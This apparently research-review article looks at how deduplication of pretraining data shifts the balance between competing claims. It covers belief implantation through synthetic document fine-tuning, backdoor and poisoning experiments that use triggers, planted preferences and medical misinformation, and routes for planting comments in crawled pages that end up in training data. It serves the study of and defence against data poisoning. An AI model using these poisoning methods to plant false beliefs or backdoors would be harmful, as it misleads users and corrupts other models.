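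The test wouldn't be hard to build, because *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) already uses biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom have conflicting biographies. Researchers could state one version of each disputed fact in ten different wordings and the other in ten identical copies, swap the treatments for half of the people, and then vary the counts. The number of copies needed to match the effect of ten paraphrases would show how much a paraphrase filter changes the balance between claims, compared with a filter for exact copies.

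The closest evidence is about documents in the prompt rather than in training data. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. Some sets contained different documents from the web, and others contained GPT-4o's rewordings of a single document. All four models changed their answers more often with rewordings (70 to 77% of cases) than with different documents (63 to 68%). The comparison used only 200 questions, and GPT-4o's rewordings may have been clearer than the web pages.

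The advantage shrank when the prompt began with one document on each side. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then responded more to different documents than to rewordings, though some smaller models still responded more to rewordings. Conflicting documents in the prompt seem to make at least one large model give less weight to repetition. In pretraining, the two sides of a dispute usually appear in separate documents, so they are rarely in the model's context together.

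Repetition can also override a preference for better sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 models two tables with conflicting facts about invented people, places and organizations. Most favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. The researchers then repeated the social media table:

| How the prompt presented the social media claim | Average change in preference | Which source the models favoured |
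|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different accounts | 34 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30 points | Social media |
| One table naming both accounts | 6 points | Government |

Adding a second account had much less effect than adding a second copy of the text. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Merging the tables worked much better, and it preserved the fact that two accounts had made the claim. A filter that keeps only one copy of a document also removes the repetition, but the model usually can't tell how many sources there were.

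## How does deduplication change how common a claim looks?

Suppose a company makes claim A in a press release, and 1,000 documents on the web repeat it: 600 verbatim copies, 300 light edits and 100 rewordings. Another 200 documents, each by a reporter who investigated independently, make a rival claim, B, so B has 200 sources while A has one.

The table shows A's share of the documents after different kinds of deduplication. It assumes that each filter makes no mistakes and keeps one document from every group it merges.

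| What the filter merges | Documents for A | Documents for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 200 | 83% |
| Exact copies | 401 | 200 | 67% |
| Exact copies and light edits | 101 | 200 | 34% |
| Everything from A's press release | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| All documents that make the same claim | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Claim A has a large majority in the raw data but loses it once the filter removes lightly edited copies. A model's answers follow these document counts only to the extent that training makes the model match frequencies, and style, source and later training can all weaken that match.

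The last two rows differ only in what happens to B. A filter that compares only meaning can't produce the 0.5% in the fourth row, because B's reports agree with one another just as A's documents do. Such a filter removes consensus along with copies, and if it worked perfectly on single claims, it would leave one document saying that the Earth is round and one saying that it is flat.

### Less than perfect filters

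Real filters can leave more than one near-copy of a claim. If near-duplicate removal ran on 32 separate shards, as in the pipeline that *Olmo 3* describes, about 32 of A's near-copies would survive along with the 100 rewordings, so A's share would be 40% instead of 34%.

To get to 0.5%, a filter has to detect when reports share a source. Embeddings alone do this poorly, since they place independent reports of an event almost as close together as rewrites. Metales and colleagues tried measuring the share of names, dates and figures in a later report that are missing from an earlier one. They counted the later report as a copy if less than 40% were new. This test caught 91% of the rewrites that one language model produced and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of 63 real pairs of articles that shared a source. Journalists who rewrite a press release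 usually add names and figures.

Even a 1% error rate can make a claim with many independent reports look much less common. B's 200 reports form 19,900 pairs, so the test would wrongly link about 199 of them. If the errors fell at random and the pipeline merged chains of linked documents, roughly 160 of the reports would end up in one cluster, and B would have about 34 documents left. Real errors are probably concentrated among a few similar articles, which would remove fewer reports, and the 1% rate is itself a rough estimate.

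Most news stories have far fewer copies than A. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. Of the 12,243 groups of copies, about 62% involved just two outlets and 165 involved more than ten. The sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so the real groups must be larger.

### Whether a claim is true and how many people hold it

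The best way to treat repeats depends on whether the model should be good at judging if A is true or at estimating how many people believe it.

For the first question, a copy adds no evidence unless whoever made it also checked the claim. The ideal training set would therefore keep one document per source, which gives B its large majority. For the second question, the copies can be the evidence. If 600 people post the same slogan, exact deduplication reduces their posts to one, even though each came from a different person.

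Not every copy of a claim represents another supporter. Metales and colleagues classified 123 pairs of copied news articles by how the copying happened. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers partly checked them. In 52 pairs, both outlets ran the same agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Two editors may have separately decided to print an agency story, but an owner may have made a single decision to run an article in all of its papers.

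| Kind of repeat | Evidence that the claim is true | Evidence that people hold it |
|---|---|---|
| A crawler saves the same page twice | None | None |
| Papers with one owner share an article | None | Weak |
| 600 people post the same slogan | Little | Strong |
| 200 reporters investigate separately | Strong | Some, since 200 people reached the same view |

The raw data doesn't reliably measure how many people believe a claim either, because a few people write a great deal, most write nothing, and some documents repeat a claim only to deny it. In the example, 83% is A's share of publications, which could be very different from its share of believers.

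Counting sources doesn't fully settle whether a claim is true. In one simulation by Metales and colleagues, half of the true claims had a single source, so a rule that required two sources rejected all of those. Removing copies can also reduce support for true claims. The researchers inserted true and false claims into real news articles and had language models judge them. When they showed Llama 3.2 one report from each group of copies instead of every report, its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 10 percentage points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims too. The rate for Microsoft's phi4 fell by only 2.4 points.

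People also have trouble telling copying from independent agreement. In four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when one source was repeated as when independent sources agreed. Database researchers face a similar problem when they combine conflicting records. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava account for copying between sources when they try to find the true value.

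### How models estimate public opinion

The text a model trains on affects its estimate of public opinion. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted models to particular sets of online news, television or radio. The models' answers helped predict how people who followed those media responded to surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions were better for people who followed the media more closely. This suggests that changing the mix of documents could change a model's estimate of how common a view is, though changing which outlets a model trains on alters the data much more than removing repeats does.

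A model's judgements of truth and popularity also seem to be linked. Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, took climate claims that three models had correctly labelled as false and reworded them to sound uncertain. The models then no longer answered "false" in about 25% of cases, and in about half of cases with wordings such as "It is believed that". That is partly reasonable, because people can indeed believe a false claim.

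The researchers also asked the models to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how often people make each kind of statement. When GPT-4o-mini's estimate was ten points higher, the odds that it would not label the statement false were about twice as high. For the other two models, the odds were 1.3 and 1.6 times as high. The link was fairly weak, and plausible wording might have both raised the estimates and made the models less likely to label a statement false.

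How an experimenter asks a model about popularity also affects the answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on 59 economics questions from a US survey. In emulation, the model answers as an individual respondent many times, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model states the percentages directly. The table gives the average error for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model before and after post-training. The error is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the survey.

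| Model | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | 27% | 22% |
| After post-training | 43% | 19% |

The pretrained model's emulation was no better on this measure than splitting the answers evenly among the options, which would give an error of 27%. It beat an even split on a second measure that penalizes near misses less. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest estimation error, at 14%.

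Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, also found that direct questions work better for a post-trained model. They asked GPT-4o-mini about 84 policy questions for each of 20 demographic groups. In 77% of the 1,680 cases, asking for percentages came closer to the real survey than simulating 20 respondents did. The simulated respondents agreed with one another far too often.

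The frequency argument applies most directly to emulation with a pretrained model, where each answer is a sample from what the model learned to predict. Estimation, where the model states a percentage, can draw on other text, such as a news report that 62% of voters support a policy. So removing 600 copies of a slogan might change the emulated answers a lot and the stated percentage very little. But if the filter removed most reports of the poll, the reverse could happen.

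Powdthavee and Geiger note that people widely underestimate how many others support climate action, and they found the same bias in the models they tested. The models were less accurate for poorer countries with less internet access. This may be because the estimates depend on how much people in a country write online, but those countries differ in many other ways. None of these studies trained the same model with and without deduplication, so its effect on opinion estimates remains unmeasured.

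### Keeping one copy per crawl

Deduplication can keep more than one document from each group of near-duplicates. When building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues found that keeping more copies can produce better models. They first removed near-duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, working back from the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on them scored little better on benchmarks than one trained on data that hadn't been deduplicated. Their final recipe, which compares pages only within each snapshot, left five times as much text and gave better scores.

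To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013. Deduplicating it against the newer snapshots had removed about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on the removed text, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

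The corpus still had the better pages, since it kept their newer copies. But a page that many crawls had saved now had no more weight than junk that appeared once. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that thinning out clusters of fewer than about 100 may do harm. *DataComp-LM* offers two similar explanations for its own results: either only large amounts of duplication hurt, or removing duplicates across a whole corpus discards many good documents.

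Keeping one copy per snapshot gives more weight to claims that stay online longer. If A's and B's pages all lasted equally long, A's share would still be 34%. If each of A's pages appeared in 40 snapshots and each of B's in only 10, A would have 101 × 40 = 4,040 documents to B's 2,000, a 67% share. A company can keep a press release on its site for decades, while news sites close or move their archives. The FineWeb experiments measured the models' benchmark scores, not their estimates of how common any claim was.

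### Repeating or reweighting documents

A pipeline can also remove duplicates across the whole corpus, record how many there were, and repeat some of the surviving documents during training. *FineWeb2* calls this rehydration. It describes an earlier scheme that repeats documents from larger clusters more often, up to ten times. Under that scheme, A's cluster of 900 near-copies would count as eight documents, and A's share would be 108 out of 308, or 35%.

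FineWeb2's developers found that very large clusters tended to contain poor text, as did documents with no duplicates at all. They therefore set the number of repeats for each cluster size according to how much of its text their quality filters removed. The size that lost the least got ten repeats, and sizes that lost more than average got one. This generally improved benchmark scores. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, describes weights that rise with cluster size but level off for very large clusters. Such schemes use repetition as a sign of quality, so they could favour a claim that a handful of outlets reprinted over one that 200 reporters each wrote up once.

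He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, keep every document but sample the more common ones less often. They measure how common a document is with a simple model that predicts each token from the three before it. If P is the probability this model gives to each token wᵢ, a document x with N tokens has a commonness of

p(x) = (∏ P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₃, wᵢ₋₂, wᵢ₋₁))^(1/N).

A document's sampling weight falls as p(x) rises. In the main experiments, the least common documents had about ten times the weight of the most common. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 38.6% on 12 tasks with this method, compared with 37.4% with ordinary near-duplicate removal and 36.8% with neither.

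Because of the tenfold limit, this method can't fully offset 1,000 repeats. If all of A's documents had the lowest weight and all of B's had the highest, A would still have a third of the total. If A's rewordings instead had the same weight as B's reports, A's share would be 49%. The method could also reduce the weight of an independent report written in stock newspaper phrases. He and colleagues measured perplexity and task accuracy, which don't show whether the balance between competing claims changed.

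### A copy budget that rises and falls

Wang and colleagues set the number of copies according to how often a passage occurs and how long it is. For a passage with C copies and L characters, the initial budget is

T = ⌈1 + (g − 1) · max(0, 1 − L/512)⌉, where g = C · 0.97^(C−1).

The brackets mean rounding up. The factor 0.97 comes from imagining that copies fall at random into about 33 shards and that a copy survives only if it is alone in its shard. As C grows, g rises to a peak at about 33 copies and then falls toward zero. The formula gives these budgets:

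| Copies in the corpus | Kept if 100 characters long | Kept if 300 characters long | Kept if 512 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 33 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A short sentence that starts with 33 copies can therefore end up more common in the training data than one that starts with 600. The method makes sense for removing menus and copyright notices, but it can make the less common of two slogans the more common one. The final counts can be higher, because the program keeps a repeated stretch if deleting it would remove fewer than 100 characters.

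Wang and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models on about 295 billion tokens from each version of an educational web corpus. Their method, which keeps a few copies of repeated passages, averaged 52.9% across eight benchmarks, compared with 52.1% for keeping one copy. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the scores were 28.1% and 24.3%, so keeping a few copies may help models retain facts. However, Natural Questions doesn't include disputed claims, and a cruder method that removed repeated passages within shards scored 28.7%.

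### Marking duplicates without deleting them

A corpus can also keep duplicates and label them, as *Institutional Books* does with scanned books from Harvard Library. About 9% of the paragraphs belong to duplicate clusters, and 96% of these clusters span more than one book, often because publishers reprinted a work. For example, John Galsworthy's play *The Pigeon* appears in three volumes and an anthology. The reprints are redundant for a model learning the play, but useful to a historian studying what people read. The developers deleted only two clusters, both versions of a library notice about fines, with about 40,000 copies in total.

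Marking duplicates doesn't change how common each claim is until someone uses the labels. In the example, A would still have 83% of the documents, but a developer could choose any other share the labels allow. Labels for near-duplicates wouldn't identify A's 100 rewordings, so they could lower its share only to 34%. The library project released the labelled text without training a model to compare these choices.

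No single set of sampling weights can fully reflect both how likely a claim is to be true and how widely it circulates. A developer might avoid this compromise by training on one copy of each text, with a note of where it came from and how many outlets published it. The model could then learn that A has one source but circulated widely. To test this, researchers could insert pairs of invented claims like A and B into a corpus, train models with each treatment of repeats, and ask the models whether A is true and how many outlets reported it.

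## Can many reworded documents make a model believe something false?

Researchers have shown that fine-tuning a finished model on thousands of documents that assume a false claim can make the model assert the claim and, if it is plausible, use it in other tasks. The evidence from pretraining is more limited, because planted documents make up a tiny share of pretraining text and often compete with documents that state the truth. Published chatbot tests involving real propaganda campaigns don't separate the effects of training from those of web search.

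### Forty thousand documents about one false fact

The clearest evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes many documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train another model to predict their text, as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues, who devised the belief tests that used the wrong cake temperature, start with several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. A language model proposes types of documents for that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then writes and revises them.

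Each false fact got 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens in all. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. They did this separately for 24 false facts of four kinds:

| Kind of false fact | Example | How well the belief held up |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Well |
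| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Well |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Well on most tests |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often poorly under scrutiny |

The models used the false facts when writing code, reasoning about consequences and making rough estimates. The false law of gravity changed one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models kept most of the false beliefs through a four-turn debate and when instructions warned them that their recent training contained something false. Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the beliefs, and models switched between the true and false answers partway through in no more than about 10% of cases. All the documents were in English, but the models gave the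 false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Success depended heavily on how plausible the model found the claim before fine-tuning. The probability it initially assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. The model's own ratings of the claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

A stricter test checked whether the model's internal activity differed consistently between planted falsehoods and true statements. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier could pick out most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Its successes don't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" unusually often, and the classifier may have relied on traces of that.

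### Paraphrases or varied documents?

In one experiment directly relevant to paraphrase removal, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document paraphrased the same description.

Varying the documents made little difference to how the model answered direct questions about the false fact, but a large difference to whether it used the fact in related reasoning. So paraphrases were enough to make the model assert the claim, but not to make it believe the claim as fully as varied documents did. Lee and colleagues likewise found explanations more useful than paraphrases, so a filter that removes close paraphrases could leave the most effective documents in place.

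Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents, trying 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and belief in the egregious facts kept increasing with more documents.

With the amount of training held constant, models learned the more plausible facts about as well from a small set of documents repeated many times as from a much larger set. But for one egregious fact, reducing 40,000 documents to 2,000, each seen 20 times, lowered belief on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

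Højmark and Scheurer (2026) found something similar at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as reported in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed at about 20.5 million and used longer documents, averaging 2,100 tokens. In several experiments, three passes over a third of the documents changed the model's answers and behaviour more than one pass over all of them. The smaller set was still varied in both studies, so neither shows that thousands of copies of a single text would work as well.

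Højmark and Scheurer also often found that a model could state a planted fact when asked but ignored it in a task where it should have mattered. Writing documents closer to the subject of the task helped.

The documents' content mattered much more than their apparent credibility. When Slocum and colleagues replaced invented people and institutions with well-known ones, or removed them altogether, they saw no clear change in belief. Making the documents more consistent with the false story and having them support it more directly increased belief much more than making them realistic. Li and colleagues found that models favored newspapers over novels, but their documents disagreed with one another, so a model could gain by learning which sources to follow, whereas the synthetic documents in Slocum and colleagues' study all agreed.

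Documents may not need to state a belief to instil it in a model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one belief about the self, such as being incapable, but words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. On parts of a questionnaire that the training didn't cover, the models chose answers expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. These were beliefs about the speaker, so the result may not extend to facts about the world. If it does, a filter that compares stated claims would find no claims to match in such documents.

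### Labels saying that a document is false

Slocum and colleagues also put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version identified which parts were wrong. Both weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked, the model easily identified the labelled documents as untrustworthy, but it didn't seem to apply that judgement while learning from them.

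One treatment did prevent the belief. The researchers trained the model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend the false claims were true. When they tested it without that instruction, it no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role, which did not affect its ordinary answers.

The labels probably did so little because they change only the start of the document. The training loss still covers hundreds of tokens that assume the false fact, and learning the fact helps the model predict them. A normal fact-check argues against the claim throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that debunking a claim spreads it.

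### Damage to a model's sense of what is real

Some apparent belief in a planted claim could be a general tendency to treat invented things as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents describing unusual model behaviours, then asked them about unrelated names. After this training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the Tyrell Corporation, the fictional company in *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3% before.

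They found that much of the damage came from training a model that had already been through post-training. So they trained the earlier, pretrained version on the documents instead and added the resulting change in parameters to the finished chat model. The combined model assigned an 18% probability to the Tyrell Corporation being real. With five ordinary false facts, the same method slightly lowered belief in the planted claims (82 against 93 on a scale of 100) but avoided 73% of the increased tendency to treat made-up entities as real. A model can therefore pick up specific false claims without most of the wider confusion.

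Slocum and colleagues' results are probably less affected than this suggests, because they began each document with a marker that they excluded from the loss. In tests by Nutter and colleagues, such a marker lowered the average probability that the Qwen model assigned to made-up entities being real from 59% to 28%.

Training on many false facts can also teach a model to accept new ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a short statement of its fact. They then used the same position to state a false fact that the model had never seen. On simple questions, the model used the new fact as its own knowledge 86% of the time after training on 10,000 facts, compared with 9% before training. Under pressure, it abandoned these new facts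 more readily than facts it had learned by training on documents about them.

### When true and false documents compete

The synthetic documents in these experiments all supported the same false fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) mixed true and false versions instead. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on questions and statements about 52 subjects, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Marseille. The wording varied in style, including social media, news, encyclopedias, forums and academic writing.

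| Share of documents giving the false version | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

Usually, 25 to 35% of answers matched neither version, so with equal numbers of true and false documents, roughly 40% of answers were correct and 30% false. If the models had only matched the frequencies in the new documents, correct and false answers would have been equally common. Their earlier training presumably gave the truth a modest advantage.

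A model's preference often stayed the same over many checkpoints and then suddenly flipped. The researchers measured how much the correct answer's lead over the false one shrank, and it shrank more for well-known, concrete facts than for specialized ones. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that false claims take hold more easily when they are plausible, because well-known facts start with a larger lead to lose.

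The experiment exaggerates what would happen in an ordinary corpus, because the models trained only on these 52 subjects. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false documents but not the number of wordings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of paraphrases from that of repetition.

### Planting claims during pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested the effect of planting false claims in pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, replacing 0.1% of the text with planted material. In one version, this material was dialogues that favoured one side in each of 100 comparisons. Half the comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other half were factual, and the dialogues supported the false answer, such as Mont Blanc being taller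 than Everest.

The researchers then trained the models as chat assistants, first on good answers and then on preferences between answers. Across model sizes, the poisoned assistants still favoured the planted side more often than clean ones did. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California. This bias needed no special phrase in the prompt, so it could affect any user who asked about the topic.

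The result is important because the planted claims survived post-training, but it is limited evidence about the effect of rewording. The researchers wrote 40 training questions for each comparison, or 4,000 dialogues in all. If a dialogue averaged 100 tokens, filling 100 million tokens would have required repeating each one about 250 times, spread over five chat formats. Much of the effect may therefore come from repeating the same text. The test also only compared the probabilities of two prepared replies, and didn't measure whether the models used the claims in other tasks or defended them.

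A hundred million tokens divided among 100 comparisons is a million tokens per claim, the bottom of the range in which Slocum and colleagues saw fine-tuning produce belief. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with a different attack, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. When that attack made up 0.001% of the data, it still worked after post-training.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues trained models from scratch on the Pile after replacing some of its text with misleading medical articles written by a language model. In one test they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (one million of 100 billion) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content, but standard medical benchmarks didn't reveal the difference.

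Two thousand articles is a small number, but the effect was also small. The study measured how often the model wrote something medically harmful, which could increase without the model consistently asserting any particular false claim. The study is therefore better evidence of a general shift in what the model writes about vaccines than of a new belief.

### Why 250 documents isn't the number for beliefs

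In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. With 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

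The number needed hardly depended on the amount of clean text. Training the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount made little difference either. By contrast, the Hubble models usually memorized inserted passages less when the rest of the corpus was five times as large.

One explanation for the difference is that the trigger has no competition. It appears only in the poisoned documents, so no amount of clean text trains the model to do anything else after it. A false claim usually does have competition, and a larger corpus contains more of it. Suppose that one document in ten million gives the true date of an event, and someone plants 250 documents with a false one:

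| Documents in the corpus | Documents with the true date | Planted share of documents giving a date | Planted share of documents with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 71% | 100% |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 20% | 100% |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 2% | 100% |

If training roughly matches frequencies, the number of documents needed to make a model believe a disputed claim grows with the corpus, even though the number needed for a trigger stays constant. A claim about something no one else has written about is more like a trigger, because no other documents contradict it, however large the corpus is. A few hundred documents might be enough for such a claim, but Souly and colleagues didn't test this.

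Learning to respond to the trigger is also simpler than learning a belief. The trigger appears in the prompt exactly as it did in training, and the model only has to produce gibberish. A belief has to hold across different wordings and affect other tasks, and paraphrased documents fell short of this in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

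They also did not test whether the behaviour survives post-training. When they taught another model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences and gibberish persisted through post-training, but an attempt to make models comply with harmful requests did not.

The largest corpus Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens, so 250 poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart. GLM-4.5 trained on 23 trillion tokens, where the same number of documents would be about 90 billion tokens apart. Chang and colleagues proposed that a model forgets a fact between encounters if they are too far apart. If they are right, a fixed number of documents can't be enough at every scale, at least for facts.

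### The Pravda network

The most discussed real case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, much of it copied or machine-translated from Russian state media and Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It argued that the sites' purpose might be to get into the training data of language models, since they attract so few human readers.

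NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 with 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers and debunked them in 48%. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to articles from the network.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates. The researchers asked four chatbots about the network's claims. The chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers and cited the network's sites in 8%. Most of these citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that established outlets had barely covered, so the researchers attribute them to gaps in reliable information, not to successful manipulation of the models.

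The two sets of figures are hard to compare. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a question that assumed it was true, and with a request to produce content promoting it. The last two would raise NewsGuard's rate. The academic study was small and covered fewer chatbots, so it can't rule out larger effects on other subjects or products.

Neither study isolates training. Many chatbots search the web and place the pages they find in the prompt. A link to a particular recent article is much better explained by search than by anything the model learned in pretraining. The distinction matters because the two routes work so differently:

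| | Through training | Through web search |
|---|---|---|
| When a new article can have an effect | When developers train a model on text that includes it | As soon as a search engine indexes it |
| What happens if the article disappears | The trained model stays the same | The chatbot can no longer retrieve it |
| What decides its influence | Competing documents, repetition, later training | Search ranking, competing results, how the model weighs sources |
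| Whether training-data deduplication can help | Possibly | No |

An answer without a citation doesn't prove that the model learned the claim in training, since a chatbot can use a page it found through search without citing it. A better test would turn search off and ask models from before and after the network's expansion about claims that appear almost only on its sites. It would also ask about similar claims that the network never published, to rule out an improvement in general knowledge.

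## Would deduplication stop a coordinated campaign?

Ordinary deduplication probably wouldn't stop a campaign that publishes one claim in many wordings, and it does even less against claims planted in comments on other people's articles. Paraphrase-level deduplication should remove some of the reworded articles, but nobody has measured how many, and it would also delete genuine reporting. Defences based on where a text came from avoid some of these problems, but each works only against certain kinds of campaign.

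### From a comment box to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. Without posting anything on real websites, they took archived pages from a 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text (a question and answer averaging 37.5 words), and ran the pages through the main steps of the Olmo 3 pipeline.

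| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three rows multiply to 5.5%, so the overall estimate is

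0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. That is a small share, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's training corpus. A campaign that wanted its text on 250 pages in the final corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages chosen at random.

The true figure could easily be several times lower. The first row includes every page with comments, even those where posting requires an account. In the platform breakdown by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted comments without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, and spam protection not visible in an archived page would lower it further.

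The estimate also comes from a single pipeline. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) applied the same filters to text from three extraction programs and found that 61% of the pages that passed did so with only one program's text. They weren't studying comments, but a planted comment gets through only if its page does, so a different extraction program could let through a largely different set of them.

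Some routes into the training data are closed for reasons unrelated to deduplication. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million automated advertising slots in the same crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisements load only when someone opens the page in a browser.

### Why comparing whole documents misses comments

Graf and colleagues found that adding a document-level deduplication filter made no difference to survival. They note that current pipelines work mainly on whole documents and don't separate a page's own text from what its users add. They don't explain why deduplication in particular had no effect, but the amount of shared wording may explain it.

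Suppose that two 500-word pages on different subjects carry the same 38-word comment. Each page has 496 five-word sequences, and 34 of them lie inside the comment. If the pages share nothing else, their Jaccard similarity is

s = 34 / (496 + 496 − 34) ≈ 0.035.

At that similarity, FineWeb's MinHash settings would match the pages less than once in 10 billion tries. s would reach 0.5 only if the pages were about 55 words long and the comment made up two-thirds of each. So comparing whole documents misses identical comments almost as often as reworded ones.

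Two other results fit this explanation and suggest that whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with planted comments passed the filters about as often as pages with their original comments (5.5% and 7.2%). When a language model revised the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, their survival rate didn't improve significantly.

The deduplication result is weaker evidence about a full corpus. If the filter compared only the sampled pages with one another, it couldn't have found copies of those pages in other crawls. Olmo 3's developers removed about 75% of their web documents as duplicates, so many pages carrying planted comments would be removed too. But one version of each page would usually remain, and keeping the version from the latest crawl makes a recently added comment more likely to survive.

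The pipeline's final step looks inside documents, but it removes only repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. A 37.5-word comment is about 225 bytes, so even thousands of identical comments would normally stay. A lower minimum would remove identical comments, but it would also remove many stock phrases and still miss paraphrases.

Embeddings of whole documents would miss short comments too, so paraphrase-level deduplication could help against them only if it compared passages or single claims.

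Machine rewriting doesn't reliably remove planted claims either. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 300 pages containing a comment that favoured one company or product over another. The claim survived in 65.3% of them. Strings of random characters, which other attacks rely on, survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting could make deduplication harder, since identical comments would probably be worded differently afterwards.

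### What the comments did to models

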